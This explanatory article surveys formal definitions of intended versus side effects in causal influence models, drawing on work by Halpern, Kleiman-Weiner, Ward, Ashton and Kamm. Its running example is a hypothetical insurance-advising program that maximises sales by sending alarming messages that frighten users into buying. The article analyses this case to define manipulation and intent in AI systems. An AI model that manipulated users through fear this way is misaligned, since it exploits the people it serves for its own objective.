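# Formal definitions of intended effects in causal models of AI agents

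## Causing an effect and aiming at it

Anything an agent does has many effects, and the agent usually acts for the sake of only a few of them. Someone who drives to work burns fuel, warms up the engine and gets to the office, but makes the trip only to get to the office. In everyday speech, getting to the office is an "intended effect" and the others are "side effects". Moral philosophy and criminal law both rely heavily on this distinction. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of computer scientists and cognitive scientists has tried to define it mathematically for both people and artificial agents. They describe the agent's decision with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. An effect counts as intended if it is one of the reasons the agent chose the act, either as an end or as a means. Any other effect of the act is a side effect,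 even if the agent foresaw it.

AI researchers need such a definition because several of their other concepts depend on one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) notes that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but that one group studying lies told by language models left this condition out because intention had no clear definition for such systems. The same problem arises for manipulation, blame and legal responsibility. The paper's definition of intention builds on an earlier one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), and the two use mostly the same formal tools.

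### An adviser that sells insurance

A hypothetical program that advises people on insurance can send its user one of two messages. After the plain message, the user stays calm and buys nothing, and the program gets utility 0. After the alarming message, the user becomes anxious and buys insurance. The purchase adds 10 to the program's utility and sending the alarming message subtracts 1, for a total of 9. A program that maximises utility will therefore send the alarming message.

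The message could work in at least two ways. It may contain a figure for flood damage that both persuades the user to buy insurance and upsets them. The message then causes the purchase and the anxiety separately, and the diagram is a fork. Or the message may persuade the user only by frightening them, in which case the diagram is a chain from the message to the anxiety to the purchase.

```
FORK
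  Message ──> Anxiety
  Message ──> Purchase ──> Utility
  Message ─────(cost)────> Utility

CHAIN
  Message ──> Anxiety ──> Purchase ──> Utility
  Message ────────────(cost)─────────> Utility
```

Someone watching the program cannot tell these cases apart, because the messages, the users' anxiety and the sales are the same in both. Reading the program's objective doesn't help either, since anxiety isn't part of it. Still, most people would describe the two cases differently. In the fork, the anxiety looks incidental, because the program would do just as well if users never became anxious. In the chain, the program makes its sales through the users' anxiety.

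Pairs like this are familiar from ethics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner open with the best known, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the "loop" variant, the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. The collision is then on the causal path to the rescue, rather than on a separate branch as in the original case, and people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible. In an example from Ward and colleagues, which also has separate branches, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He aims at the payout, so the destruction of the car is a side effect.

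### Equations, interventions and policies

A structural causal model makes the diagrams exact by adding equations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model with two kinds of variable, endogenous and exogenous. The model explains each endogenous variable as a function of its parents in the diagram and of an exogenous, or background, variable. The exogenous variables are the only source of chance, and their values determine all the others. The arrows may not form a cycle.

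Write D = 1 for the alarming message and D = 0 for the plain one, A = 1 if the user is anxious, B = 1 if the user buys, and U for the program's utility. With no chance involved, the two versions look like this:

| | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for anxiety | A = D | A = D |
| Equation for purchase | B = D | B = A |
| Equation for utility | U = 10B − D | U = 10B − D |
| Result of the plain message | A = 0, B = 0, U = 0 | A = 0, B = 0, U = 0 |
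| Result of the alarming message | A = 1, B = 1, U = 9 | A = 1, B = 1, U = 9 |
| Alarming message, anxiety held at 0 | B = 1, U = 9 | B = 0, U = −1 |

The two columns of equations are algebraically equivalent, because A = D and substituting D for A in the chain gives the fork. They still differ as causal claims, because a structural equation has a direction. The right-hand side determines the left, and the equation describes what would happen if something changed the right-hand side from outside.

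Such a change is an intervention. Intervening on anxiety means replacing the equation A = D with a constant, such as A = 0, and leaving every other equation alone. This is usually written do(A = 0). It is as if a friend sat beside the user and calmed every worry as it arose, without changing the message or the user's judgment about floods. The last row of the table shows that in the fork the sale goes through and the program still gets 9, while in the chain the sale falls through and the program is penalized for an alarming message that achieved nothing. All the formal definitions use this difference. They test either whether the agent would have chosen differently without the effect, or whether another act would have been at least as good if the effect were guaranteed.

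An influence diagram sorts the nodes into three kinds: decisions, such as D, which the agent controls; chance nodes, such as anxiety and purchase (Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes); and utilities, which the agent tries to maximize and which have no outgoing arrows. If the arrows represent causation, it is a causal influence diagram. Adding the equations and the probabilities of the background variables makes it a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Only the decision node has no equation, and the agent supplies one by choosing how to act.

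Everitt and colleagues illustrate the format with a system that recommends posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how much the user clicks. The designers are happy for the system to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to polarise the user to make the clicks more predictable. This example mixes the fork and the chain, since the posts lead to clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Real systems are likely to resemble this mixture more than either pure version of the adviser.

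To add chance and information to the example, suppose that half of all users already have insurance and never buy more, and that the program can see which users these are. Existing cover becomes a chance node C, whose background variable is a fair coin flip. An arrow from C to D, called an information link, shows that the program observes C. The equation for purchase changes so that only uninsured users buy. A setting is a complete assignment of values to the background variables (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this a "context"). This example has two settings, one with existing cover and one without. The setting and the program's behaviour together determine everything else in the model.

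The program now follows a policy, a rule that assigns a message to each possible observation. With two observations and two messages, there are four policies. The expected utility of a policy is its average utility over the settings, weighted by their probabilities. Alarming an uninsured user yields 9, alarming an insured one yields −1, and the plain message always yields 0. Alarming everybody therefore has expected utility ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Alarming only the uninsured gives 4.5, alarming only the insured gives −0.5, and alarming nobody gives 0. The optimal policy is to alarm uninsured users and send insured users the plain message.

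Everitt's group and Ward's both use only models with one decision node. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task, which is how they fit reinforcement learning into these models.

### The agent's model and the world

A diagram of this kind can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent takes it to be, and whether an effect counts as intended may depend on which. Suppose the adviser learned from sales records in which anxious users bought more often, and it plans with the chain, where anxiety leads to the sale. In fact, users buy only because of the flood figures, which also make them anxious, so the true diagram is the fork. Anxiety is then a means to the sale in the adviser's model, although in reality it is a by-product that contributes nothing to the sale.

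The agent's model is the natural choice for judging intention, since people aim at things based on what they believe. Ward and colleagues use a standard example from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not run the pedestrian over in order to kill his uncle, because he thought they were two different people. The objective reading is more useful to an outsider who can observe only the agent's behaviour but can change the environment to see how the agent adapts.

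Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for the agent's uncertainty by making their definitions relative to an "epistemic state", which consists of a set of possible causal models with their settings, a probability for each, and a utility function. An adviser could give the fork a probability of 0.7 and the chain 0.3. For blame, they also allow probabilities other than the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and sincerely believes it is harmless, they would judge the doctor by the probabilities that reading the literature would have given.

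### Which sense of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three headings: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Kieran Setiya keeps this division in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). For example, a writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, may be typing intentionally, and may be typing with the further intention of producing an opening sentence. Philosophers have mostly asked what unifies the three. The formal work does not address that question and defines only the third, the intention *with which* an agent acts.

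Anscombe's most famous example shows why the choice matters. A man pumps poisoned water into the cistern of a house. Suppose he knows about the poison, but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she holds that his reply is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. (She also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so.) Setiya describes a man who keeps pumping for pay after he discovers the poison, and concludes that this man poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. The disagreement is over the word "intentionally". The narrower question is what the pumping is for, and a man who truly cares only about his wages is not pumping with the intention of poisoning anyone.

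Even if the adviser in the fork did not intend the user's anxiety, it might still have made the user anxious intentionally, in Setiya's usage. Criminal law also has a category, oblique intent, for side effects that the person knew were virtually certain. The definitions identify what explains the choice, but they do not directly determine whether the choice was excusable.

Anscombe also provides an informal version of the fork and the chain. She orders the descriptions of an action so that each gives an intention in the action as the previous one describes it. For the chain, the order would be sending the message, frightening the user, and making the sale. The program sends the message "to frighten the user", and it frightens the user "to make the sale". In the fork, the program sends the message "to make the sale", and frightening the user is not part of the explanation.

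Donald Davidson's early theory, which Setiya summarises, is even closer to the mathematics. On this view, when we say what intention someone acts with, we redescribe the act in terms of their favourable attitude towards acts with some feature and their belief that this act has that feature. In a causal influence model, the utility function corresponds to the attitude and the equations correspond to the belief. Davidson later came to think that his theory could not account for intentions about the future, such as the intention to review a book one has not yet opened. A model with a single decision cannot represent such intentions either.

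In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman argues that intentions are distinct states of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, and that they are typically parts of plans that coordinate what a person does over time. He also argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. For example, it can be rational to attempt two things while knowing that only one can succeed. Whichever succeeds, the person did it intentionally, but intending both would have been inconsistent with what the person knew.

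Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also distinguish intending an act from intending an outcome. They say an agent intends an act if it performs the act, had at least one alternative, and could not expect more utility from any other option. Because an alternative is required, an epileptic's seizure doesn't count as an intended act. The adviser intends to send the alarming message in both versions, since sending it has an expected utility of 9 against 0 for not sending it, but this doesn't determine whether the adviser intends the anxiety.

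### Belief-desire-intention logics

Computer scientists had formalised intention long before they turned to causal models. Bratman's theory inspired a family of belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics, formal languages with operators for a software agent's attitudes. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a primitive, as basic as belief and desire and not reducible to them. The other classic logic, by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, defines intention instead. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) presents a simplified version of their definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if three conditions hold: it believes the outcome has not yet come about and prefers that it eventually does; it keeps this goal until it believes the outcome has come about or never will; and it believes it can bring the outcome about by its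 own action.

Neither logic separates the fork from the chain. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a patient who intends a filling and believes that pain always comes with it may or may not intend the pain, and whoever writes the model decides which. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent does not in general have to intend every consequence it believes will follow from what it intends, but it automatically "prefers" whatever it is convinced of. An adviser that is certain from the outset that its message will cause anxiety, and stays certain until the anxiety occurs, therefore meets all three conditions for intending the anxiety in both the fork and the chain.

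Ward and colleagues object that BDI frameworks usually take intention as primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. The first objection fits Rao and Georgeff better than Cohen and Levesque, but the second applies to both. Their logics start from beliefs and goals that a designer can write down, whereas training a neural network produces a large array of numbers with no such list. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, also found no consensus on a logical account of intention, and noted that the logics and the working BDI systems had developed separately. Someone must also supply the equations for a causal model of a trained system, and the system's own beliefs may be just as hard to read. But an engineer can at least measure how users respond to each message, or calm the users down and see which message the program sends.

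## Two tests: removing an effect and guaranteeing it

### Removing nodes from the diagram

The first definition of this kind came out of research on moral judgment. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to predict how people judge someone who diverts a runaway trolley, and they needed a rule for working out what that person was aiming at. Their rule operates on an influence diagram and has four steps:

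1. Solve the diagram for the policy with the highest expected utility.
2. Find the "best foreseen outcome" of that policy. Each complete way things could turn out gets a score, its utility multiplied by its probability, and the highest score wins.
3. Remove some set of nodes and solve the diagram again. If the best policy is now a different one, the agent's choice depended on those nodes.
4. Keep only the minimal sets, which are those with no smaller set inside them that would also change the policy. The agent intends these nodes, with the values they have in the best foreseen outcome.

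Step 2 matters only when chance plays a part. The insurance adviser, for example, alarms uninsured users and sends insured ones the plain message. An uninsured user buys with probability ½ and brings in 9, for a score of 4.5, while an insured user scores 0. The best foreseen outcome is therefore the one with an anxious customer and a sale. The paper uses a single outcome because efficient planning programs also plan for a likely state of the world and replan if something else happens.

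In the basic trolley case, saving the five people on the main track adds 5 to the agent's utility, and the death of the man on the side track subtracts 1. The agent still throws the switch when the nodes for the man are removed, so his death is a side effect. Removing the nodes for the five makes the agent leave the switch alone, so saving them was intended. The diagram also includes a small penalty for departing from the default of doing nothing. Without this penalty, if the side track were empty, removing the five would leave the agent indifferent between throwing the switch and doing nothing, and its best policy might not change. In the adviser example, the alarming message's penalty of 1 serves the same purpose.

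Because the test compares whole policies, it also covers plans. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track. One switch would divert it onto a side track with five people, and a second would divert it from there onto an empty track. The best policy is to throw both switches. That policy depends on the one person and on the five, since there would be no point in throwing the first switch without the one, or the second without the five. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent intends to save all six.

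Deleting a node requires a decision about the equations that refer to it. In the chain version of the adviser, where the message sells insurance by frightening people, the equation for purchase is B = A. If anxiety is deleted, this equation refers to a variable that no longer exists. One could connect the purchase directly to the message, but then the sale would go through as before and no means would ever count as intended. A second option is to hold anxiety at 0. A third is to hold it at 1, its value in the best foreseen outcome, but that is a different test.

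Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls removing nodes "a little ambiguous" and replaces it with a procedure. The procedure starts from the last node in the diagram and works backwards, skipping any node that no decision influences. At each remaining node, it forbids the value the node takes in the best foreseen outcome, whatever values its parents take, and solves the diagram again. If the best policy changes, that node belongs to the intention. Forbidding a decision always changes the policy, so for decision nodes the procedure checks whether the agent does worse. This fits the 2015 paper's treatment of its own examples, such as what the agent would do if the trolley hit a man without killing him.

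For an effect that either happens or doesn't, forbidding the foreseen value means preventing the effect, so the procedure is the same as the removal test. With three or more values, the procedure doesn't specify which value replaces the forbidden one. Suppose the alarming message sells a premium policy worth 10 to the program, and a basic policy would be worth 8. If the procedure forbids the premium sale and the user buys the basic policy instead, the message still brings in 8 − 1 = 7, so the program still sends it and the premium sale counts as unintended. If the user buys nothing instead, the message brings in −1, so the program doesn't send it and the premium sale counts as intended.

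### Guaranteeing the effect under another act

In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rebuilt the definition on structural equations. Under their definition 4.1, an agent intended an act *a* if the agent had an alternative and EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a′*) for every available act *a′*, where EU is expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. The result depends heavily on which acts the model lists as available. Someone who obeys a gunman intended the act if the model lists refusing and dying as an option, and otherwise did not. They also discuss Donald Davidson's climber, who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and who finds the idea so upsetting that he loses his grip. On their analysis, he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go, although he might have done so on purpose had he stayed calm. The inequality also implies that nobody intends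 an act they rank second best, which is odd in the case of a smoker who lights up against their own better judgment.

Definition 4.4 covers effects. It needs a set of variables O that the agent may have been trying to affect, and a reference set REF(*a*) of alternative acts, which never includes *a* itself. The agent intends to affect O by doing *a* if O is part of some set O′ (possibly O itself) that meets two conditions:

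```
(a)  Σ Pr(M,u) · U(M,u; A←a)  ≤  max  Σ Pr(M,u) · U(M,u; A←a′, O′←o′(a))

(b)  Σ Pr(M,u) · U(M,u; A←a)  >  max  Σ Pr(M,u) · U(M,u; A←a′, O*←o*(a))
     for every strict subset O* of O′

     (each maximum is over the acts a′ in REF(a))
```

Both sums run over every pair of causal model M and setting u that the agent considers possible, weighted by that pair's probability. The left-hand side is the expected utility of *a*. On the right-hand side, the agent does *a′* instead, but the variables in O′ still take the values o′(*a*) that they would have under *a*.

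Suppose the variables in O′ would turn out as they do under *a* whatever the agent did. Condition (a) requires that some alternative would then be at least as good as *a*, so the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer *a*. Condition (b), minimality, requires that no smaller part of O′ would have been enough. The empty set is one such part, so *a* must be strictly better than everything in the reference set when no outcome is guaranteed. An agent that picks one of two equally good acts therefore intends no effect by picking it rather than the other.

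This is the guarantee test, and Ward and colleagues keep its structure, including the reference set. In their example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and would not water them if they were sure to grow anyway. They also prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, it intentionally causes at least one outcome of that variable under their own. Ward and colleagues' definition applies directly to particular outcomes, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a second definition to get from a variable to an outcome.

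The adviser has only two messages, so the reference set for the alarming message can contain only the plain one. The table compares the utilities of the two messages, first with the effect prevented under both and then with it guaranteed under both.

| Version and effect | Effect prevented: alarming vs plain | Effect guaranteed: alarming vs plain | Verdict of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, anxiety | 9 vs 0 | 9 vs 0 | Side effect |
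| Fork, purchase | −1 vs 0 | 9 vs 10 | Intended |
| Chain, anxiety | −1 vs 0 | 9 vs 10 | Intended |
| Chain, purchase | −1 vs 0 | 9 vs 10 | Intended |

The two tests therefore agree with each other. They also match the intuition that the program makes its sales through the user's anxiety only in the chain. Ashton finds the same agreement in a case from English law, in which a plane owner bombs the plane for the insurance money. Under both definitions, the owner does not intend the passengers' deaths.

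### Several reasons at once

Definition 4.4 uses a larger set O′ because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gets 50 units of utility if Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella dies. If the bomb could not affect Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and if it could not affect Sibella, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Under a test applied to one death at a time, Louis would therefore count as intending neither.

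Testing both deaths together solves the problem. Assume that Louis doesn't expect to be caught, so that planting the bomb is worth 100 to him. If either Rufus or Sibella alone were certain to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50. If both were certain to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100, the same as planting it. The pair passes the test and neither death passes alone, so the pair is minimal and Louis intends both deaths.

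The 2015 definition can handle this case too, because it removes sets of nodes. Ashton's repaired version cannot, because it tests nodes one at a time. He notes the problem in his own example, where a plane owner holds two insurance policies and would plant the bomb for either payout, so the definition counts neither payout as intended. He suggests going back to sets, or merging events that have the same causes and that the agent values in the same direction.

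The moral philosopher Frances Kamm describes a test that avoids the problem without using sets. Under the "Counterfactual Test" in *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025), an outcome is intended if its absence would give the agent *some* reason not to act, even if other reasons outweighed it. If Rufus were going to survive, the value of planting the bomb would fall from 100 to 50. That is a reason against planting it, so Rufus's death was intended.

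The drawback is that any welcome extra effect may also count as intended. Suppose that in the fork, where anxiety plays no part in the sale, the program also earns 0.1 for each anxious user. The alarming message is then worth 9.1, and losing the 0.1 would be some reason not to send it. Under definition 4.4 the anxiety is still a side effect, because guaranteeing the purchase is enough to make the plain message better (10 against 9.1), while guaranteeing the anxiety makes the plain message worth only 0.1.

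Minimality is needed because condition (a) alone allows irrelevant effects. In the ordinary fork, guaranteeing both the purchase and the anxiety makes the plain message worth 10, so the pair satisfies condition (a). The purchase alone also satisfies it, so the pair is not minimal and the anxiety is excluded. Similarly, if Louis gets 100 for Rufus's death and nothing for Sibella's, the two deaths together satisfy condition (a), but only Rufus's is needed.

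Ward and colleagues give another example. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for any one of these benefits alone. Giving also puts her on the charity's newsletter list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6. Giving is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 4, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 8, so she would not. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, which makes all three intended. Joining the newsletter list is in no minimal set, so it is not intended.

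Larger sets are needed in the example because the agent would still choose the act after getting one of the benefits for free. This differs slightly from the paper's explanation, which introduces larger sets for cases in which no single reason is enough to make the agent act. If the gift cost 10, each benefit would be even further from justifying it alone, yet no larger set would be needed. Giving would be worth only 2, while keeping the money with one benefit guaranteed would be worth 4.

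### Choosing the reference set

The 2015 definition compares the agent's policy with every other policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a smaller reference set and justify this with three examples where the choice of alternatives changes the verdict.

In the first, a philanthropist values each school and each clinic he supports at 1 and pays an overhead of 1 for running any program. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8. Program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses program 1.

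In the second, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or save nobody. Each life is worth 10. Any rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble, and saving Tom and Jim subtracts another 10.5 because it would ruin a new pair of shoes. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so the rescuer saves George.

In the third, a man chooses between two jobs. Each pays $1,000, which adds 5 to his utility, and involves a nuisance, which subtracts 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the second would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the first job, for a utility of 7 rather than 6.

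The table gives the utility of the best alternative in the reference set when one or both effects are guaranteed. An effect passes if that utility is at least as high as the utility of the agent's chosen act.

| Act and its utility | Reference set | Best alternative with the effect guaranteed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: 8 | Program 2, nothing | Schools: 9; clinics: 5 | Schools |
| Program 1: 8 | Nothing | Schools: 5; clinics: 4; both: 9 | Schools and clinics |
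| Save George: 9 | Nothing | George alive: 10; shoes intact: 0 | George's life |
| Save George: 9 | Save Tom and Jim | George alive: 18.5; shoes intact: 19 | George's life and the shoes |
| First job: 7 | No job | Money: 5; girlfriend: 3; both: 8 | Money and girlfriend |
| First job: 7 | Second job | Money: 6; girlfriend: 9 | Girlfriend |

Adding alternatives to the reference set can either remove an effect from what an agent intends or add one. Adding program 2 removes the clinics from what the philanthropist intends, while adding the second rescue includes the shoes in what the rescuer intends. No general rule such as "use all the alternatives" gives the intuitive answer in every case. Under that rule, the philanthropist intends to support only schools, a result that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call problematic.

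They expect readers to suspect that this freedom makes the definition ad hoc, and offer several reasons for restricting the set. Checking every possible act may take too much computation. People often compare what they are doing only with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them. The set can also include the act that society regards as moral, as in the shoes example. More generally, they suggest including whatever act would be appropriate from each reasonable viewpoint, and accept that people may disagree about which acts those are.

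The result can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the chain adviser has a third option, a friendly message that sells just as well without upsetting anyone but costs 3 to produce, for a total of 7. Compared with the plain message, the program intends both the anxiety and the sale. Compared with the friendly message alone, it intends neither, since guaranteeing the anxiety, the sale or both leaves the friendly message at 7, below the alarming message's 9. The program prefers the alarming message to the friendly one only because it costs 2 less. An auditor who used the friendly message as the baseline would conclude that the program did not intend to make anyone anxious.

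A more sympathetic view is that reasons depend on what one is comparing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* illustrates this with a dinner for vegetarians. The guests' diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but it is no reason to make lasagna rather than mushroom risotto. On this view, the verdict on the philanthropist no longer looks strange. He prefers program 1 to doing nothing because of the schools and the clinics, but he prefers it to program 2 because of the schools alone, since program 2 supports more clinics. The odd result arises because the definition takes the best alternative from the whole set and gives a single answer. The verdicts do not conflict if one compares the act with one alternative at a time and names that alternative in the answer.

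Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, goes further and argues that intention is a relation between an agent, an act and an alternative. In his version of Anscombe's poisoner, Ben is being paid $3,000,000 to pump gas into a house, discovers a family inside and reluctantly carries on. It sounds false to say that Ben intends to kill the family, but natural to say that he intends to kill them *rather than* stop pumping. It also sounds false to say that he intends to kill them rather than let them live, because he would happily take the money and spare them if he could.

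This supports having a reference set, but not the verdicts that definition 4.4 gives. Suppose the money is worth 3 to Ben and the deaths −2, so pumping is worth 1 and stopping 0. If the family were going to die anyway, stopping would be worth −2. So under the definition, the deaths are not intended even when stopping is the only alternative, whereas Peet says that relative to that alternative they are. Peet is concerned with what Ben has committed himself to doing, while the formal definitions are about which effects explain his choice.

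For that narrower question, the reference set seems more like a part of the question that people leave out in everyday speech than a flaw. But someone still has to specify it when applying a law or safety standard that refers only to whether a system intended something.

### Kamm's party

The adviser example gives no reason to prefer one test to the other, but a case devised by Kamm does. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) recounts it. A host wants to give a party for fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not give it if that meant cleaning up alone. But the guests will feel indebted and help clean up, so the host goes ahead.

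Suppose the fun is worth 5 and being left with the mess costs 6. With the guests' help, the party is worth 5, and giving no party is worth 0. The two tests now disagree about the help:

- **Removal test:** Without the help, the party is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the host would not give it. The help counts as intended.
- **Guarantee test:** If the guests were going to turn up and help anyway, giving no party would still be worth 0, because there would be nothing to clean. That is below 5, so the help does not count as intended. Guaranteeing the fun without a party would be worth 5, which equals the value of the party, so the host intends only the fun.

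The tests can disagree when the value of an effect depends on which act the agent performs. Suppose there is one effect and two acts, and take the difference between the utility of the chosen act and that of the alternative. The removal test checks whether this difference is negative when the effect is absent under both acts. The guarantee test checks whether it is zero or negative when the effect is present under both. If the effect is worth the same under either act, the difference is the same in both situations, so the tests must agree except in ties. This holds in every row of the adviser table, where the difference is 9 for anxiety in the fork and −1 for everything else. The guests' help with cleaning is worth 6 after a party and nothing without one, so the difference is −1 when the help is absent and 5 when it is present, and the tests disagree.

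The tests can also disagree in the opposite way. Suppose the flood figures and the fear would each be enough to sell the insurance, so the user buys if the message is alarming or if the user is anxious for any other reason. Preventing the anxiety changes nothing, because the figures are still enough to sell the insurance and the alarming message still brings in 9. By the removal test, the anxiety is therefore a side effect. But if the user were going to be anxious anyway, the plain message would bring in 10, so by the guarantee test the anxiety is intended. The guarantee test seems too strict here, because the program would send the same message to a user who could not be frightened.

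The informal summary in the 2018 paper does not separate the two tests. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that an agent who does *a* intends an outcome φ if he would not have done *a* "if *a* had no impact on whether φ occurred". An act can have no impact on an outcome because the outcome will not happen either way, which gives the removal test, or because it will happen either way, which gives the guarantee test. When they discuss Louis, they mention both possibilities in one sentence, saying that Rufus may be wearing a bomb-proof vest or may be about to die of a heart attack. The inequality in definition 4.4, however, expresses the guarantee test. They also describe the 2015 definition in terms of "fixation", in which fixing certain nodes makes another act at least as good, and they say it gives the same results in the standard examples. Ashton's reading fits the 2015 wording better, and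 on that reading the party would be an exception.

Kamm sides with the guarantee test. She uses the party case to argue against the simpler form of the Counterfactual Test, under which an agent intends an effect if they would decline to act because it would be missing. The host would not give the party without the guests' help, but does not give it *in order* to be helped. Kamm therefore distinguishes doing something because an effect will occur from doing it in order to bring the effect about. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, harm that one intends, as an end or a means, is harder to justify than harm that one merely foresees. Kamm adds a third category, effects that an agent counts on without aiming at them, and calls the result the doctrine of triple effect.

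Her argument relies on two kinds of reason. Fun is the host's primary reason, the goal that makes a party worth considering. The mess would defeat that reason, but the help cancels that objection and so restores the case for the party without becoming one of its goals. In a blog post on the case, the philosopher Pruss (2011) first considers whether the host's reason is the absence of any leftover mess, but he rejects this idea because nobody throws a party in order to have no mess. He concludes that the absence of a mess only cancels a reason against the party. The numbers in the example support his conclusion, since the host would also have no mess to deal with after staying in alone.

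Liao grants that the distinction is plausible for the party but doubts that it makes a moral difference. He compares the party to a dinner at an expensive restaurant. We invite a very rich friend for the pleasure of his company, but only because we foresee that he will insist on paying. His payment, like the cleaning, only removes an obstacle to the evening, yet we seem to be taking advantage of him. Liao thinks the party host manipulates the guests in a similar way and would do better to ask them for help.

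In her 2025 article, Kamm applies the distinction to a more serious case. An air force bombs a military facility, knowing that civilians nearby will die and that the community's grief will stop it from quickly rebuilding the site. Bombing the facility would be pointless if it were rebuilt quickly. Kamm maintains that the deaths are a condition of the bombing but not an aim, and she proposes a test. Suppose the bombs destroy the facility but the civilians survive. If the attackers would not then take even an easy, safe and undetectable extra step to kill them, they had not intended the deaths.

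One of Liao's earlier examples counts against this check. At a party, our mortal enemy asks us to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains a kind he is deathly allergic to. We pass it, hoping he will die, but would make no further attempt if he decided not to eat any. We still meant to kill him when we passed the tray.

The check is also of limited use for the agents in these models, which do whatever maximises their utility. A host left alone with the mess would gain 6 from a free hint that got the guests to help, so a utility-maximising host would give it. An attacker who would lose everything when the facility was rebuilt would also take the free extra step. Only an agent with some further objection to securing the effect, such as a person with scruples, would refuse and be cleared by the check. In these models, that objection would have to appear in the agent's utility function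 or as a limit on its options.

The reference set matters here too. Suppose the host could have invited colleagues instead, who are more fun (worth 6) but never help clean up, so their party would be worth 6 − 6 = 0. If the colleagues were guaranteed to clean up, their party would be worth 6, more than the 5 from the party with friends. Under the guarantee test, the host now intends the help when inviting friends rather than colleagues. This seems right, because the host chose the guests partly for their willingness to clean.

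When there is no such alternative, the guarantee test can be too lenient. Suppose that in the fork, users who receive the alarming message complain unless they are too anxious to do so, and a complaint lowers the program's utility by 12. The program sends the message and gets 9 as before. If users stayed calm, the message would yield 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 and the program would not send it, so the removal test counts the anxiety as intended. The guarantee test does not. If users were anxious whichever message they got, the program would still send the alarming one, because the plain message would lead to no purchase and no complaint, for a utility of 0. The party example has the same structure, but here it is much harder to accept that the anxiety is only a side effect, because the program relies on it to prevent complaints.

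## Intending a particular outcome in particular circumstances

A surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer because removing part of the lung is the only way to save the patient's life. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. Under definition 4.4, which applies the guarantee test to whole variables, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived. But the surgeon was aiming only for survival, which is one of that variable's two values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case to motivate their second definition, 4.8, which identifies which outcome was intended.

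### The best outcome the agent considers possible

Under definition 4.8, an agent intends to bring about O = o by doing *a* if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intends to affect O by doing *a*, in the sense of definition 4.4.
2. The agent gives some positive probability to a situation in which *a* leads to O = o.
3. Of all the values of O that the agent considers possible results of *a*, o is the best. Fixing O at o gives at least as much expected utility as fixing it at any of the others.

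Suppose the operation works with probability 0.3, the patient's survival adds 10 to the surgeon's utility, and operating lowers it by 1. Operating is then worth 3 − 1 = 2, and not operating is worth 0. If the patient's fate were the same without the operation as with it, not operating would be worth 3, which is more than 2, so the surgeon intends to affect the patient's fate. Survival and death are both possible results of operating. Operating is worth 10 − 1 = 9 with survival fixed and −1 with death fixed, so the surgeon intends survival. This holds even though the patient died, because none of the conditions requires the intended outcome to happen.

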